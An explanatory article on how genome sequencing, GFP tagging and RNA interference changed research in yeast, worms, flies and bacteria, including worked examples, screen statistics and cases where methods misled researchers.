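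The approach worked very well for a gene then called YDL120. Yeast without it could not grow on glycerol, which suggested a fault in the mitochondria, the compartments that release energy from food. Specialists traced the fault to the way mitochondria handle iron. The gene's protein resembled human frataxin, whose gene is defective in Friedreich's ataxia, a disease of the nervous system. Adding the human gene repaired the yeast. These findings gave researchers their first explanation of the disease's biochemistry.

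Oliver calls it a rare case, and says the project explained fewer genes than its members had hoped. He gives two reasons. Biologists know little about how yeast lives in the wild, so they don't know which harsh conditions to test. The yeast genome also contains many pairs of similar genes, often left over from an ancient duplication of the whole genome, and one gene in a pair can make up for the loss of the other. By 2022, about 18% of yeast's protein-coding genes still had no known function. More than a third of these also exist in humans, so they are unlikely to matter only to yeast.

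Geneticists had placed 46 genes on chromosome XVI by studying mutants, but 14 of them still had no identified counterpart in the finished sequence. Researchers knew the effects of mutations in these 14 genes but not which sequences they corresponded to, whereas they more often had a gene's sequence without knowing what the gene did.

The gene lists also keep changing. Every release of WormBase, the worm researchers' shared database, has changed the recorded structure of some genes, and new genes often appear.

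### What the latest genomes added

Repeated sequences were the main obstacle to finishing these genomes. If a stretch repeats many times in a row and the whole row is longer than a read, the software can't distinguish ten copies from a hundred. Newer machines read much longer pieces. Morishita's *CGC1, a new reference genome for Caenorhabditis elegans* describes how a team combined two kinds of these machines in 2025. One produced reads of 15,000 to 20,000 letters with about one error per thousand. The other made more errors, but its longest reads exceeded 150,000 letters. The researchers laid the longest reads across the gaps and corrected the errors in them with the more accurate reads. They had to assemble 43 of the gaps by hand.

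The new version of the worm reference genome has 106.4 million letters and no gaps. The older version, which researchers had believed complete since 2005, has 100.3 million. Nearly all the added sequence consists of repeats, including a row of 107 copies of the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery that builds proteins. The gene list changed little. Of the 19,972 protein-coding genes in the older version, 99.1% still encode the same protein. The team also found 183 possible new protein-coding genes, but only 13 have support from proteins that researchers had detected, and 106 of the 183 are copies of one gene.

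Even the highest figure would add less than 1% to the list, whereas the first yeast genome multiplied the number of known genes by eight. The burst of discovery of protein-coding genes in the worm is largely over. The long reads let researchers ask a different question, about what the repeats are and how they change. Morishita says researchers could not study this in many of these regions until the new assembly made them visible.

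The fruit fly genome is further from completion. In 2014, *The Release 6 reference sequence of the Drosophila melanogaster genome* reported that the project had effectively exhausted the older technique, which required growing pieces of fly DNA in other cells. The paper predicted that further progress would need very long reads that avoided this step. In 2025, *Genetic variation in recalcitrant repetitive regions of the Drosophila melanogaster genome* used such reads to add about 8 million letters, raising the share of the female genome in the main assembled sequences from 76% to 81%.

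The Y chromosome remains the hardest part of the genome to sequence. It has about 40 million letters, and *Digital Kennison* (2026) puts the assembled portion at less than half. Long reads have helped, but sequencing machines strongly underrepresent some of its simplest repeats, such as AAGAG repeated many times. Males are infertile without this chromosome, yet researchers have confidently placed only a limited number of protein-coding genes on it.

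## GFP: watching proteins and cells in living organisms

A list of genes does not show which cells use a gene, when they use it, or where in the cell its protein ends up. In the late 1980s biologists had three main ways to find out. They could add an antibody that sticks to the protein, add a probe that sticks to its messenger RNA, or attach a bacterial gene whose enzyme produces a blue dye. Chalfie (2008) recalls in *GFP* that all three required killing the animal, preserving it and making its tissues leaky enough for the chemicals to enter. Each image showed a single moment, so biologists had to compare different animals to follow a change during development.

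Green fluorescent protein (GFP) comes from the jellyfish *Aequorea victoria*. It absorbs ultraviolet or blue light and gives off green light. A researcher can add its gene to a transparent animal such as the worm, shine blue light on the animal, and watch the same cells as it grows.

### How GFP makes its own light-emitting group

Osamu Shimomura and colleagues isolated GFP in 1962 while trying to explain why the jellyfish glows green when the protein that produces its light glows blue. GFP takes up energy from that protein and releases it as green light. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The green fluorescent protein* (2008), this ability depends on three of GFP's 238 amino acids, the serine, tyrosine and glycine at positions 65 to 67.

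The three amino acids, serine, tyrosine and glycine, react to form a ring only when GFP folds. The folded chain forms a barrel and bends the three sharply near its centre, which presses the glycine against the serine so that they bond and close the ring. The protein glows only after oxygen removes hydrogen from the neighbouring tyrosine, which links the new ring to the tyrosine's own ring in one continuous system of shared electrons. This system is the chromophore, the part of the protein that absorbs and emits light. A cell therefore needs only the gene and oxygen to make the glowing protein.

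Hardly anyone expected GFP to glow without the help of jellyfish enzymes. In 1993 a team that included Douglas Prasher, who had isolated the GFP gene, wrote that the chromophore was very unlikely to form spontaneously and probably needed enzymes. If those enzymes existed only in jellyfish, GFP would be useless as a marker in other species. In 1994 Roger Tsien's laboratory showed that the chromophore needs oxygen to form, but not enzymes. Bacteria grown with the GFP gene but without oxygen made the protein and did not glow. When the researchers let oxygen in, the glow slowly appeared, even in very dilute cell extracts, where GFP would seldom have met an enzyme.

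### The 1994 experiment

Martin Chalfie studied the six nerve cells that the worm uses to sense gentle touch. He first heard of GFP at a seminar on 25 April 1989, and the next day he called Prasher, who was still isolating the gene. They agreed to collaborate but then lost contact. Prasher concluded that Chalfie had left science, while Chalfie assumed that Prasher had failed to find the gene. In September 1992 Chalfie and a new graduate student, Ghia Euskirchen, searched a database for "fluorescent protein" and found Prasher's paper, published seven months earlier.

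Prasher sent them the gene with some extra jellyfish DNA around it. They could cut out the whole piece, or copy only the part that encodes the protein and risk introducing errors. Chalfie copied only that part. Other laboratories cut out the whole piece and saw no glow, probably because the extra DNA interfered. A researcher who believed the protein needed other enzymes to glow could easily have taken that failure as confirmation.

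Chalfie, Tu and colleagues (1994), in *Green Fluorescent Protein as a Marker for Gene Expression*, tested the GFP gene in *E. coli* and in the worm. Only the bacteria with the gene glowed green under an ultraviolet lamp. These bacteria also grew well, so GFP did not seem to be toxic. For the worm, the researchers joined the GFP gene to the *mec-7* promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls when and where *mec-7* is active. This gene encodes a protein abundant in the touch cells.

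Four of the six touch cells form in the embryo, and these glowed most strongly in young larvae. The other two form after hatching, during the first of the worm's four larval stages, and the team saw no glow in them at that stage. They did glow in 4 of 10 late second-stage larvae, all 9 early fourth-stage larvae and 7 of 8 young adults. These cells are harder to see in adults because the body is thicker and the gut glows naturally.

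The pattern largely matched what antibodies had already shown in dead worms. It therefore revealed nothing new about the touch cells, but the match let other biologists trust the marker. In one of the two worm strains that the team studied most closely, however, the touch cells were often too far forward. The other strain did not have this defect, so the researchers suspected that a stray mutation, or the amount or position of the added DNA, had caused it. If they had studied only the first strain, they might have thought this position was normal.

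### Reporters and tags

Chalfie and colleagues had built a reporter of gene activity. The cell makes free GFP whenever the *mec-7* promoter is active, and the GFP spreads through the cell and outlines its shape. A reporter shows which cells use a gene and roughly when, but it can't show where the gene's own protein goes. The glow also lags behind the gene's activity, since it appears only after the chromophore has formed and can persist after the gene has shut down because GFP is stable.

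To follow the protein itself, a researcher joins its coding sequence to that of GFP, so that the cell makes both as a single chain. Worm researchers write the reporter as *mec-7p::gfp*, where "p" stands for promoter, and the tagged protein as *mec-7::gfp*, according to Corsi and colleagues. Shengxian Wang and Tulle Hazelrigg made the first such fusion in 1994, in the fruit fly, and showed that the tagged protein could do the job of the original. This control matters because GFP is a large attachment, and a protein that no longer works may also be in the wrong place.

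### How much the paper count can tell

GFP spread quickly. Chalfie's laboratory sent out about 1,500 sets of GFP DNA before others took over distribution. Ambros and colleagues report that about 100 papers had used the phrase "fluorescent protein" before the 1994 publication, and over 54,800 had by September 2025.

The number of GFP papers is weak, indirect evidence of how much biologists learned. The total depends heavily on how one searches. In 2008 Chalfie put it at over 30,000, while the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences put it at more than 20,000. Any such total includes papers with false results, and papers that used GFP only to check that a cell had taken up some other gene, which older markers could also do. Without GFP, some researchers would have studied the same questions with antibodies.

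### Where yeast keeps its proteins

When the yeast genome was completed, biologists did not know what thousands of its genes did. A protein's location is a clue to its function. A protein in the mitochondria, for instance, probably has something to do with energy. Huh, Falvo and colleagues (2003), in *Global Analysis of Protein Localization in Budding Yeast*, set out to tag every yeast protein. They inserted the GFP sequence at the end of each gene, in its natural place on the chromosome, so that the gene's own promoter still controlled how much protein the cell made. Such insertions are easy to make in yeast, but they were difficult in most animals until CRISPR.

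The team could see 4,156 of the tagged proteins, about 75% of all yeast proteins, and sorted them into 22 locations. When GFP alone left the location uncertain, they added a red marker for a known compartment and checked whether the two colours overlapped. They located 70% of the proteins whose location had been unknown.

Much of this was a gain in speed and coverage. A year earlier, Kumar and colleagues (2002), in *Subcellular localization of the yeast proteome*, had located 2,744 yeast proteins with small tags and antibodies, in dead cells. A large enough laboratory could have continued in the same way. But other researchers could grow the GFP strains and watch the proteins move in living cells, for example when the yeast ran short of food. The GFP survey could not reliably locate some proteins, because the signal that directs them to their place in the cell is at the very end of the chain,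 where the team had attached GFP.

### A protein that oscillates between the ends of a bacterium

*E. coli* divides by building a wall across its middle. Three proteins, MinC, MinD and MinE, help it find the middle. Without them, the bacterium often divides near one end and pinches off a tiny cell with no chromosome. Geneticists knew from such mutants that MinC and MinD together block division, and that MinE somehow confines this effect to the ends of the cell.

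Raskin and de Boer (1999), in *Rapid pole-to-pole oscillation of a protein required for directing division to the middle of Escherichia coli*, attached GFP to MinD and watched it in living cells. The protein gathered at one end of the cell, then the other, over and over. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reproduces a similar image sequence for MinC, which follows MinD. Its seven images, taken five seconds apart, cover slightly more than one cycle, so a full cycle took a little under 30 seconds.

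This movement explains how the cell divides at its middle without a fixed marker there. The blocking proteins are highly concentrated at each end for part of every cycle but only pass through the middle. Their average concentration over several cycles is therefore lowest at the midpoint, where the dividing wall forms.

This discovery passes the year-before test much more clearly than the yeast survey does. GFP revealed an oscillation that decades of work with *E. coli* mutants had not. A laboratory that stained dead bacteria in 1993 would have found the protein at one end of many cells and might reasonably have concluded that it stayed there. Even researchers told to look for an oscillation would have had to kill a whole population at the same point in a cycle of less than half a minute, and they had no practical way to synchronise the cells so precisely.

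### Why identical bacteria differ

Genetically identical bacteria in the same dish contain different amounts of the same protein. Part of the variation might come from differences between whole cells. For instance, a cell with more protein-making machinery will make more of every protein. The rest might come from chance events at each gene, since a cell has only one or a few copies of a gene and often only a few of its messenger RNAs. With a single marker, a researcher can measure the total variation but can't separate the two causes.

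In *Stochastic Gene Expression in a Single Cell* (2002), Elowitz, Levine and colleagues used two colours of GFP to separate two sources of variation in gene expression. Tsien and others had already altered GFP to produce several colours, including cyan and yellow. The team put one gene for each colour into the *E. coli* chromosome, with identical promoters. They placed the genes at equal distances on either side of the point where the cell starts copying its DNA, so that it would copy both at about the same time. Conditions that affect the whole cell should make both colours brighter or dimmer together, while chance events at one gene should change only one colour.

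Let c be a cell's cyan brightness and y its yellow brightness, scaled so that both colours have the same average. We write η_int for intrinsic noise, which comes from events at the individual gene, and η_ext for extrinsic noise, which comes from differences between whole cells.

η_int² = mean of (c − y)² / (2 × mean c × mean y)

η_ext² = (mean of c × y − mean c × mean y) / (mean c × mean y)

The first formula contains a 2 because the difference between the colours includes the random variation of two genes. The second formula measures how much the colours rise and fall together. If they varied independently, the mean of c × y would equal the product of the two means, and the extrinsic noise would be zero.

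Take four imaginary cells:

| Cell | Cyan (c) | Yellow (y) | (c − y)² | c × y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 110 | 400 | 9,900 |
| 2 | 110 | 90 | 400 | 9,900 |
| 3 | 190 | 210 | 400 | 39,900 |
| 4 | 210 | 190 | 400 | 39,900 |
| **Mean** | **150** | **150** | **400** | **24,900** |

The product of the two mean brightnesses is 150 × 150 = 22,500. Then η_int² = 400 / 45,000 = 0.0089, so the intrinsic noise is about 0.09, or 9% of the average brightness. Similarly, η_ext² = (24,900 − 22,500) / 22,500 = 0.107, so the extrinsic noise is about 0.33. Most of the variation arises because cells 3 and 4 are twice as bright as cells 1 and 2 in both colours combined. The two squares add up to 0.116, the square of the total noise, so the total noise is about 0.34, which is less than the sum of 0.09 and 0.33.

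In the real bacteria, both kinds of noise were roughly 5% when the genes were fully active. When a repressor protein kept the genes mostly switched off, intrinsic noise rose to roughly 20% and extrinsic noise to roughly 30%. A cell that makes few messenger RNAs depends more on the timing of each one, just as ten coin tosses stray further from an even split, in percentage terms, than a thousand do.

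The experiment relied on GFP for a measurement clean enough to trust, and on the comparison of two identical genes to make sense of it. Suitable colours had existed for several years before anyone used them this way. Antibodies against two different proteins might have given a rough version of the result in dead cells, but uneven staining would have added its own variation.

### The helix that came from a tag

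MreB is a protein that helps rod-shaped bacteria keep their shape. It is related to actin, which forms filaments in animal cells. From 2001, microscopists reported that MreB formed a long helix just inside the cell's surface. Other biologists then used the helix in explaining how bacteria grow, separate their chromosomes and send proteins to the right end of the cell.

Matthew Swulius and Grant Jensen re-examined it in their 2012 paper *The Helical MreB Cytoskeleton in Escherichia coli MC1000/pLE7 Is an Artifact of the N-Terminal Yellow Fluorescent Protein Tag*. They flash-froze whole cells and imaged them from many angles with an electron microscope, which can show filaments without a fluorescent tag. They found long helical filaments in cells with yellow fluorescent protein attached to the front end of MreB, but none in cells with the same amount of untagged MreB. A strain with a red fluorescent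 protein inserted into a loop in the middle of MreB had no helices either.

The helix in the first strain was therefore real, but the tag had caused it. Those bacteria also still had a normal copy of the MreB gene, so their healthy shape didn't show that the tagged version worked. Other reports of helices were probably due to the limits of light microscopes, which blur details smaller than about 200 nanometres. *E. coli* is only a few times wider than that, so separate patches of protein can look like the turns of a spiral.

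Fluorescent tags also helped to correct the mistake. In 2011 several teams used them with sharper microscopy and saw short patches of MreB moving around the cell's circumference as the cell built new wall. The mistake came from relying on one tag in one position. Researchers could have found the artefact sooner by moving the tag or by checking the untagged protein with electron microscopy, though few laboratories had the microscopes for that.

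### Testing the worm's wiring diagram

In 1986, Brenner's group published a map of the worm's 302 neurons and the connections between them. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes how John White and Eileen Southgate followed each neuron through thousands of electron microscope images of very thin slices. They had hoped to use a computer, but theirs had only 64 kilobytes of memory, so they marked the prints by hand with coloured pens. The work took 15 years. The map included about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that another detects, and 600 gap junctions, which connect two cells directly. When GFP later made the neurons visible in living worms, researchers checked the tracing and found one error.

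Researchers soon used the map to propose how the worm crawls and how it backs away from a touch on the head, and they confirmed both explanations by killing the relevant cells with a laser. Other behaviors were harder to explain. Neurons in the head have so many connections that a signal could get from almost any one to almost any other in a few steps. The images also could not show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell. Physiologists could insert electrodes in larger animals, but the worm's neurons were too small for this to be practical.

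Researchers also built fluorescent sensors that detect calcium, which rises inside a neuron when it becomes active. Tsien's laboratory made one from two differently coloured versions of GFP, joined by a protein segment that changes shape when it binds calcium. The change brings the two closer together, so more energy passes from one to the other and the colour of the light shifts. Later sensors use a single GFP that becomes brighter when calcium binds.

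Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, combined such a sensor with a protein that activates a neuron when light hits it. Their worms also carried other fluorescent colours, which let the team identify each neuron by its colour and position. The researchers held each worm still, stimulated one neuron for up to half a second, and recorded the others. They moved to another neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of the measured pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

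They then used the wiring diagram to predict these responses. In their computer model, they set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from the genes that each neuron expresses. Directly wired neurons were more likely to respond to each other, and pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, however, the predictions were less accurate than assuming the same average response for every pair (R² was below zero, where 1 is perfect agreement).

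One reason is that neurons also release substances that drift to cells they don't touch, and even an accurate diagram of synapses can't show these links. A neuron called RID has few outgoing connections, yet stimulating it activated three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay inactive. The responses were weaker or absent in 18 mutant worms that can't release these substances normally. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that communicated in ordinary worms but not in the mutants.

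The experiment has its own limits. The worms carried so many added genes that they crawled at most at about a fifth of normal speed, and their signalling may have been abnormal. A poor prediction could also result from the model's assumptions rather than from the wiring diagram.

Later work by the same laboratory suggests that the assumptions were a large part of the problem. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model that allows connections only where the diagram has them, but learns their strengths from some of the recordings. Responses vary from worm to worm, so even recordings from other worms predict them imperfectly. When tested on worms left out of its training, the model did 92% as well as those recordings. Scrambling the diagram made the model's predictions much worse, and adding connections that are not in the diagram did not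 improve them.

The result does not rule out signals that travel without synapses. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, said in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that such signals may matter a great deal for individual pairs, even if they account for little of the total. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist outside the project, cautioned that the model does not show which routes the signals take.

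The wiring diagram's overall layout also doesn't match the way signals group the neurons. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) sorted 188 head neurons into groups twice with the same method, first by wiring and then by measured signals. They got 20 groups from the wiring and six from the signals. The two groupings scored about 0.1 on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means they are identical. The main exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons formed a group both times. The pharynx has only two wired connections to the rest of the nervous system.

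A laboratory in 1986 could have asked how signals travel through the worm's whole neural network, but it could not have stimulated and recorded nearly every neuron in the head. By the year-before test, fluorescent sensors and the light-activated protein that let researchers control the cells reopened research on the worm's nervous system. The old wiring map remained essential because the best model needed both the wiring and the recordings. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) notes that the functions of many of the worm's neurons are still unknown.

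## RNA interference: silencing any gene on demand

GFP can show where a protein is, but not what would happen to the organism without it. Yeast researchers could find out by deleting genes one at a time, but worm researchers had no method as quick. By 1998 they had a list of about 19,000 genes, most of which nobody had ever disabled. That year, biologists worked out how to silence almost any of these genes using RNA interference (RNAi), a process that worm cells already carry out. Double-stranded RNA makes a cell destroy messenger RNA that has the same sequence. The gene stays intact, but the cell makes much less of its protein.

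### How a cell destroys a message

Messenger RNA is normally a single strand, but RNA letters can pair as DNA letters do. A researcher can therefore make a double-stranded RNA in which one strand has the same sequence as part of a gene's messenger RNA and the other pairs with it.

Once this RNA is inside a cell, an enzyme called Dicer cuts it into pieces about 21 to 23 letters long, as *A Pre- and Co-Knockdown of RNAseT Enzyme, Eri-1, Enhances the Efficiency* describes. A group of proteins called RISC (Nobel Prize, 2018) picks up a piece and keeps one of its strands as a guide. When the guide pairs with a matching messenger RNA, RISC cuts the messenger RNA and the cell breaks down the remains. RISC can then use the same guide to cut more copies. Worms also have enzymes that make more RNA of the same sequence, which strengthens the effect.

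Cells use Dicer for their own purposes too, since it produces microRNAs such as *let-7*.

### Why double-stranded RNA was a surprise

Biologists had been trying to silence genes with RNA for years before 1998. They injected a single "antisense" strand, expecting it to pair with the gene's message and block it. As a control they injected the "sense" strand, which has the same letters as the message and so can't pair with it. In 1995 Su Guo and Kenneth Kemphues found that in worms the control silenced the gene just as well.

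In *Potent and specific genetic interference by double-stranded RNA in Caenorhabditis elegans* (1998), Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and colleagues purified the two RNA strands and injected worms with either strand alone or with both together. One of their targets was *unc-22*, a muscle gene whose loss makes worms twitch. Each strand alone had little effect, while the two together were at least ten times as potent.

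On the old explanation, the double-stranded RNA should have been the weakest of the three, because its strands are already paired with each other and neither is free to stick to a message. Also, a few molecules per cell were enough to silence a gene, so the RNA could not have been blocking the messages one by one. The earlier single-strand preparations had probably worked because they contained traces of double-stranded RNA.

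The experiment needed no new equipment. Other laboratories could already make RNA and inject it into worms, but they had no reason to test the two strands together. Fire and Mello received the 2006 Nobel Prize for the discovery.

### Silencing genes by feeding

RNA injected into a worm's body cavity silences the matching gene throughout the animal, because the effect spreads from cell to cell. This suggested that worms might also respond to RNA in their food, which in the laboratory is *E. coli*. Lisa Timmons and Fire therefore placed a piece of a worm gene in the bacteria between two promoters facing each other. The bacteria copied the piece in both directions, and the two RNA strands paired up.

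The first attempt to silence genes by feeding worms bacteria, in 1998, worked only weakly. When the bacteria carried a piece of *unc-22*, none of the worms' offspring twitched under ordinary conditions, although 85% did after treatment with a drug that reveals a partial loss of the gene. *Ingestion of bacterially expressed dsRNAs can produce specific and potent genetic interference* (Timmons, Court and Fire, 2001) traced part of the problem to a bacterial enzyme that breaks down double-stranded RNA. Bacterial geneticists already had a mutant without this enzyme, and when worms ate it, all their offspring twitched strongly.

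Feeding worked less well against other genes. For the muscle gene *hlh-1*, it affected 17% of the offspring, while injection affected nearly all of them. Worms also needed a continuous supply of the bacteria, since twitching parents that returned to normal food had normal offspring. But feeding took far less labour than injecting worms one at a time, and a laboratory could grow more of the same bacteria to repeat an experiment.

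### The first genome-wide screen

A team in Cambridge used this method to build a library of bacterial clones, each a stock of identical bacteria that made double-stranded RNA against one worm gene. In *Systematic functional analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans genome using RNAi*, Kamath, Fraser and colleagues (2003) fed the clones to young worms and examined their offspring. They looked for dead embryos, sterility, slow growth, and defects in movement or body shape. For example, they counted a worm as sterile if it produced fewer than ten offspring, when an untreated worm typically has more than a hundred.

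| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted worm genes | 19,427 | 100% |
| Genes covered by the library | about 16,750 | 86% |
| **Clones tested** | **16,757** | **100%** |
| Clones with a visible effect | 1,722 | 10.3% |
| Clones with an effect and a single clear target | 1,528 | 9.1% |

The paper counts the 1,722 clones as 1,722 genes and reports that about two-thirds of them, or roughly 1,150, had no previously known phenotype. That figure is slightly high, because the team could not assign 194 of the clones to a single gene. Two-thirds of the remaining 1,528 is about 1,020. Either way, one screen revealed the first known phenotype for more than a thousand genes, whereas Brenner's first screen in 1974 had identified about a hundred genes.

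The most common effect was death of the embryo, which occurred with 929 clones. Silencing had an effect for 21% of genes with a close counterpart in another species, such as yeast, the fly or humans, but for only 6% of other genes. Among these conserved genes, the figure was 31% for those with no near-copy in the worm genome and 12% for those with one. The near-copies may compensate for the loss, as paired genes do in yeast.

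The results also showed that the genes whose silencing killed or sterilised worms are unevenly spread across the genome. Certain regions of three chromosomes make up about 13% of the genome but contain 36% of these genes. The X chromosome has unusually few of them. The team suggested that this is because the cells that produce eggs and sperm keep much of it switched off, so genes that every cell needs can't safely be there.

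In 1997, a laboratory could already disable a particular gene by treating a large population of worms with a mutagen and searching their DNA for a deletion. For a single gene, RNA interference was mostly just faster, and a true deletion gave a more reliable answer. Searches for mutants could also have found many of the 1,722 genes, since losing them does visible harm, though linking each mutation to its gene was slow. But no laboratory could have used these methods to test most of the genome, which was necessary to see the patterns across chromosomes. RNA interference therefore renewed research on the worm by letting biologists study its whole genome, much as cheap sequencing had done for yeast.

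The other 15,035 clones, nearly 90%, had no visible effect. The worms may not have needed those genes, or the silencing may have failed. Deleting a gene in yeast avoids this ambiguity because the gene is gone, so a healthy colony shows that yeast can manage without it under those conditions.

### Filming the first two cell divisions

The library was reusable, and by late 2003 laboratories had used it or similar methods to look for genes that affect fat, lifespan and the rate of mutation. For *Full-genome RNAi profiling of early embryogenesis in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Sönnichsen, Koski and colleagues, 2005), a team in Germany made its own double-stranded RNAs, 20,326 of them, against 98% of the worm's genes. The team injected these instead of using the library because it wanted strong silencing in very early embryos.

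Filming embryos for every gene would have taken too long. The team first tested 2,093 likely genes individually and found that when silencing a gene disrupted the earliest divisions, the embryo nearly always died later. So for the remaining genes, they injected two RNAs at a time and checked whether the offspring died. If the offspring did die, the team injected each RNA separately and filmed the embryos from about 20 minutes after fertilisation until 35 minutes later, when they had four cells. The team made more than 40,000 recordings, using microscopes with the same kind of optics as Sulston's.

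At least two scientists checked each recording against a list of 45 possible defects, such as a nucleus that fails to move or a cell that starts to divide and then stops. For 661 genes, silencing reliably caused some defect in these first divisions. The researchers sorted these genes into 23 classes by their patterns of defects, and genes that work together tended to fall into the same class. For example, silencing caused visible defects for 11 of the 12 known genes for one molecular motor, and all 11 fell into the class in which the sperm's nucleus does not move towards the egg's.

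A gene of unknown function in that class is therefore probably involved in movement inside the cell. Of the 661 genes, 94 had no known function in any organism, and their classes gave biologists a first clue to what many of them do. About half of the 94 had counterparts in yeast, flies, mice, humans or the plant *Arabidopsis*.

### How many genes the screens missed

Both teams tested their methods on genes whose mutants other researchers had already described. The feeding screen detected 63.5% of 323 such genes. It found 77.9% of those whose loss kills or sterilises the worm, but only 42.2% of those whose loss causes a milder defect, such as poor movement. If it missed new genes at the same overall rate, silencing about 2,700 of the tested genes should have had an effect, not just the 1,722 it found. The German team found 62 of 65 genes known to be necessary for the first division, and two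 of the other three on a second try. Its method was stronger, but it also looked for more drastic effects.

Neurons were the worst problem. Timmons and colleagues treated worms that made GFP in every cell with double-stranded RNA against GFP. Most of the body went dark, but part of the nervous system kept glowing, whether the worms had eaten the RNA, soaked in it or received it by injection. Feeding also worked poorly in males and very young larvae. The researchers suspected that the larvae were less affected because little RNA gets through the eggshell. In the Cambridge screen, egg-laying defects were also hard to see because the worms began to run out of food as they reached adulthood.

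Simmer, Moorman and colleagues (2003), in *Genome-Wide RNAi of C. elegans Using the Hypersensitive rrf-3 Strain*, repeated the screen with mutant worms that respond more strongly to double-stranded RNA because they lack a working *rrf-3*, a gene that normally dampens the response. The screen found effects for another 393 genes, raising the total by 23%. Among 23 genes on chromosome I whose loss was known to cause mild defects, the team detected the expected defect for 11 in the mutant and 2 in ordinary worms. The mutant was no better than ordinary worms for detecting the effects of essential genes.

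Simmer and colleagues also ran the chromosome I screen more than once, and the results differed by 10% to 30%. Four genes with known mutants show how:

| Gene | Effect in mutants | Ordinary worms, Cambridge | Ordinary worms, Utrecht | *rrf-3* worms, first run | *rrf-3* worms, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mex-3* | Embryos die | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| *unc-87* | Poor movement | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
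| *hlh-2* | Embryos die | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| *gpc-2* | Embryos die | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |

Silencing *hlh-2* killed every embryo when tried in Cambridge but had no visible effect in three later attempts in Utrecht. The team suspected that the bacteria had made different amounts of RNA on different occasions.

The two *rrf-3* runs allow a rough estimate of how many detectable clones the screen missed by chance. The runs found 394 clones in common, the first found another 54, and the second another 34, for a total of 482. The first run therefore found 394 of the second run's 428 clones, or 92%. If the runs were independent, the first run's 448 clones were also about 92% of all the clones it could detect, or about 487. Together, then, the two runs missed only about five clones by chance.

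Yet in the *rrf-3* worms, only 54 of 75 known genes on the same chromosome (72%) showed any effect. Most of the missing genes were probably ones this method could hardly ever detect, so a third run would have helped little. Using the *rrf-3* mutant revealed some of them because it changed the method. Later mutants were even more sensitive. *Loss of LIN-35, the Caenorhabditis elegans ortholog of the tumor suppressor p105Rb* tested 1,749 genes. Compared with ordinary worms, *rrf-3* worms showed stronger effects for 70 of these genes, and worms without *lin-35* showed them for 113, including all 70.

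Even untreated, however, sensitised *rrf-3* worms have fewer offspring, and slightly more of their embryos die. Many of the new effects in this strain were slow growth, and some may come from the silenced gene and the *rrf-3* mutation acting together.

### Silencing the wrong gene

A guide RNA can also destroy the message of a gene the researcher did not mean to silence. A particular sequence of 21 letters has about a one in 23,000 chance of occurring somewhere in a random genome the size of the worm's, so most unintended targets are related genes that share long stretches of sequence with the intended one. Kamath and colleagues searched for such genes by computer and left the ambiguous clones out of their analysis of gene function. The German team designed its RNAs to avoid any run of 25 letters also found in another gene's message. It managed this for 84% of the worm's genes and had to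 accept some overlap for another 14%.

Kamath and colleagues measured how often silencing gave a false result by taking genes whose mutants survive and counting how often silencing killed the worms anyway. The rate was 0.4%. Simmer and colleagues found no such cases among 152 genes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. These rates are low, but the test detects only false deaths, so it would have missed an unintended target that made worms slightly slow or fat. The problem could also be more serious in other animals, as zebrafish researchers later found when they compared silenced fish with edited ones.

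### The fat screen

Gary Ruvkun's laboratory used the Cambridge library to search for genes that control fat. The researchers fed worms the bacteria together with Nile red, a dye that dissolves in fat, and looked for animals that glowed more or less than usual. They reported in 2003 that silencing any one of 305 genes reduced body fat and silencing any one of 112 others increased it. Many of these genes have counterparts in mammals, so the list looked like a source of leads for obesity research.

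Living worms that eat Nile red store the dye in acidic compartments of the gut that break down waste, not in the separate droplets where they keep fat. *A Comparative Study of Fat Storage Quantitation in Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (Yen, Le and colleagues, 2010) measured fat without a dye, using lasers to detect a chemical bond that is abundant in fat. By this measure, worms with a mutation in *daf-2*, a gene for an insulin-like receptor, had about twice as much fat as ordinary worms, although Nile red in their food had suggested that they had less.

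Ruvkun was also an author of the correction. Soukas, Carr and Ruvkun (2013), in *Genetic Regulation of Caenorhabditis elegans Lysosome Related Organelle Function*, say the original reading of the dye was wrong, and use Nile red to study the gut compartments instead. They retested 407 genes reported to affect the dye, along with 164 others involved in metabolism. Only 79 of the 571 significantly affected the dye. If all 79 came from the original list, about a fifth of the 407 passed the new test, and that is the most that could have, though a looser cutoff would have kept more.

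In the fat screen, then, the dye measured the wrong thing, and most of the reported changes in the dye were too weak or too variable to pass a stricter test. Neither fault shows that the RNA silenced the wrong genes. A dead embryo is much harder to misread than a faint glow, which may be why the original survey of the genome held up better. Of the clones that had affected ordinary worms, Simmer and colleagues were able to retest 1,718 in *rrf-3* worms, and 1,454 of those (85%) had an effect.

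### What researchers still use it for

The screens also helped geneticists find the genes responsible for visible defects in many mutant worms collected much earlier. For each mutant, Simmer and colleagues searched the part of the chromosome containing the mutation for genes whose silencing caused the same defect, then sequenced those genes in the mutant. They tried this for 21 mutants and identified the gene in seven. Three of the seven genes make worms dumpy when mutated, and two of those three encode collagens.

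Biologists also used RNA interference to study how RNA interference itself works. Kim, Gabel and colleagues (2005), in *Functional genomic analysis of RNA interference in C. elegans*, silenced genes across the genome in worms engineered to show when interference stopped working. They found 90 genes that interference appears to need, only 11 of which biologists already knew to be part of its machinery. This research continues, and a publication list from UMass Medical School includes a July 2026 paper, co-written by Mello, on proteins that help worms silence genes and pass small RNAs to their offspring.

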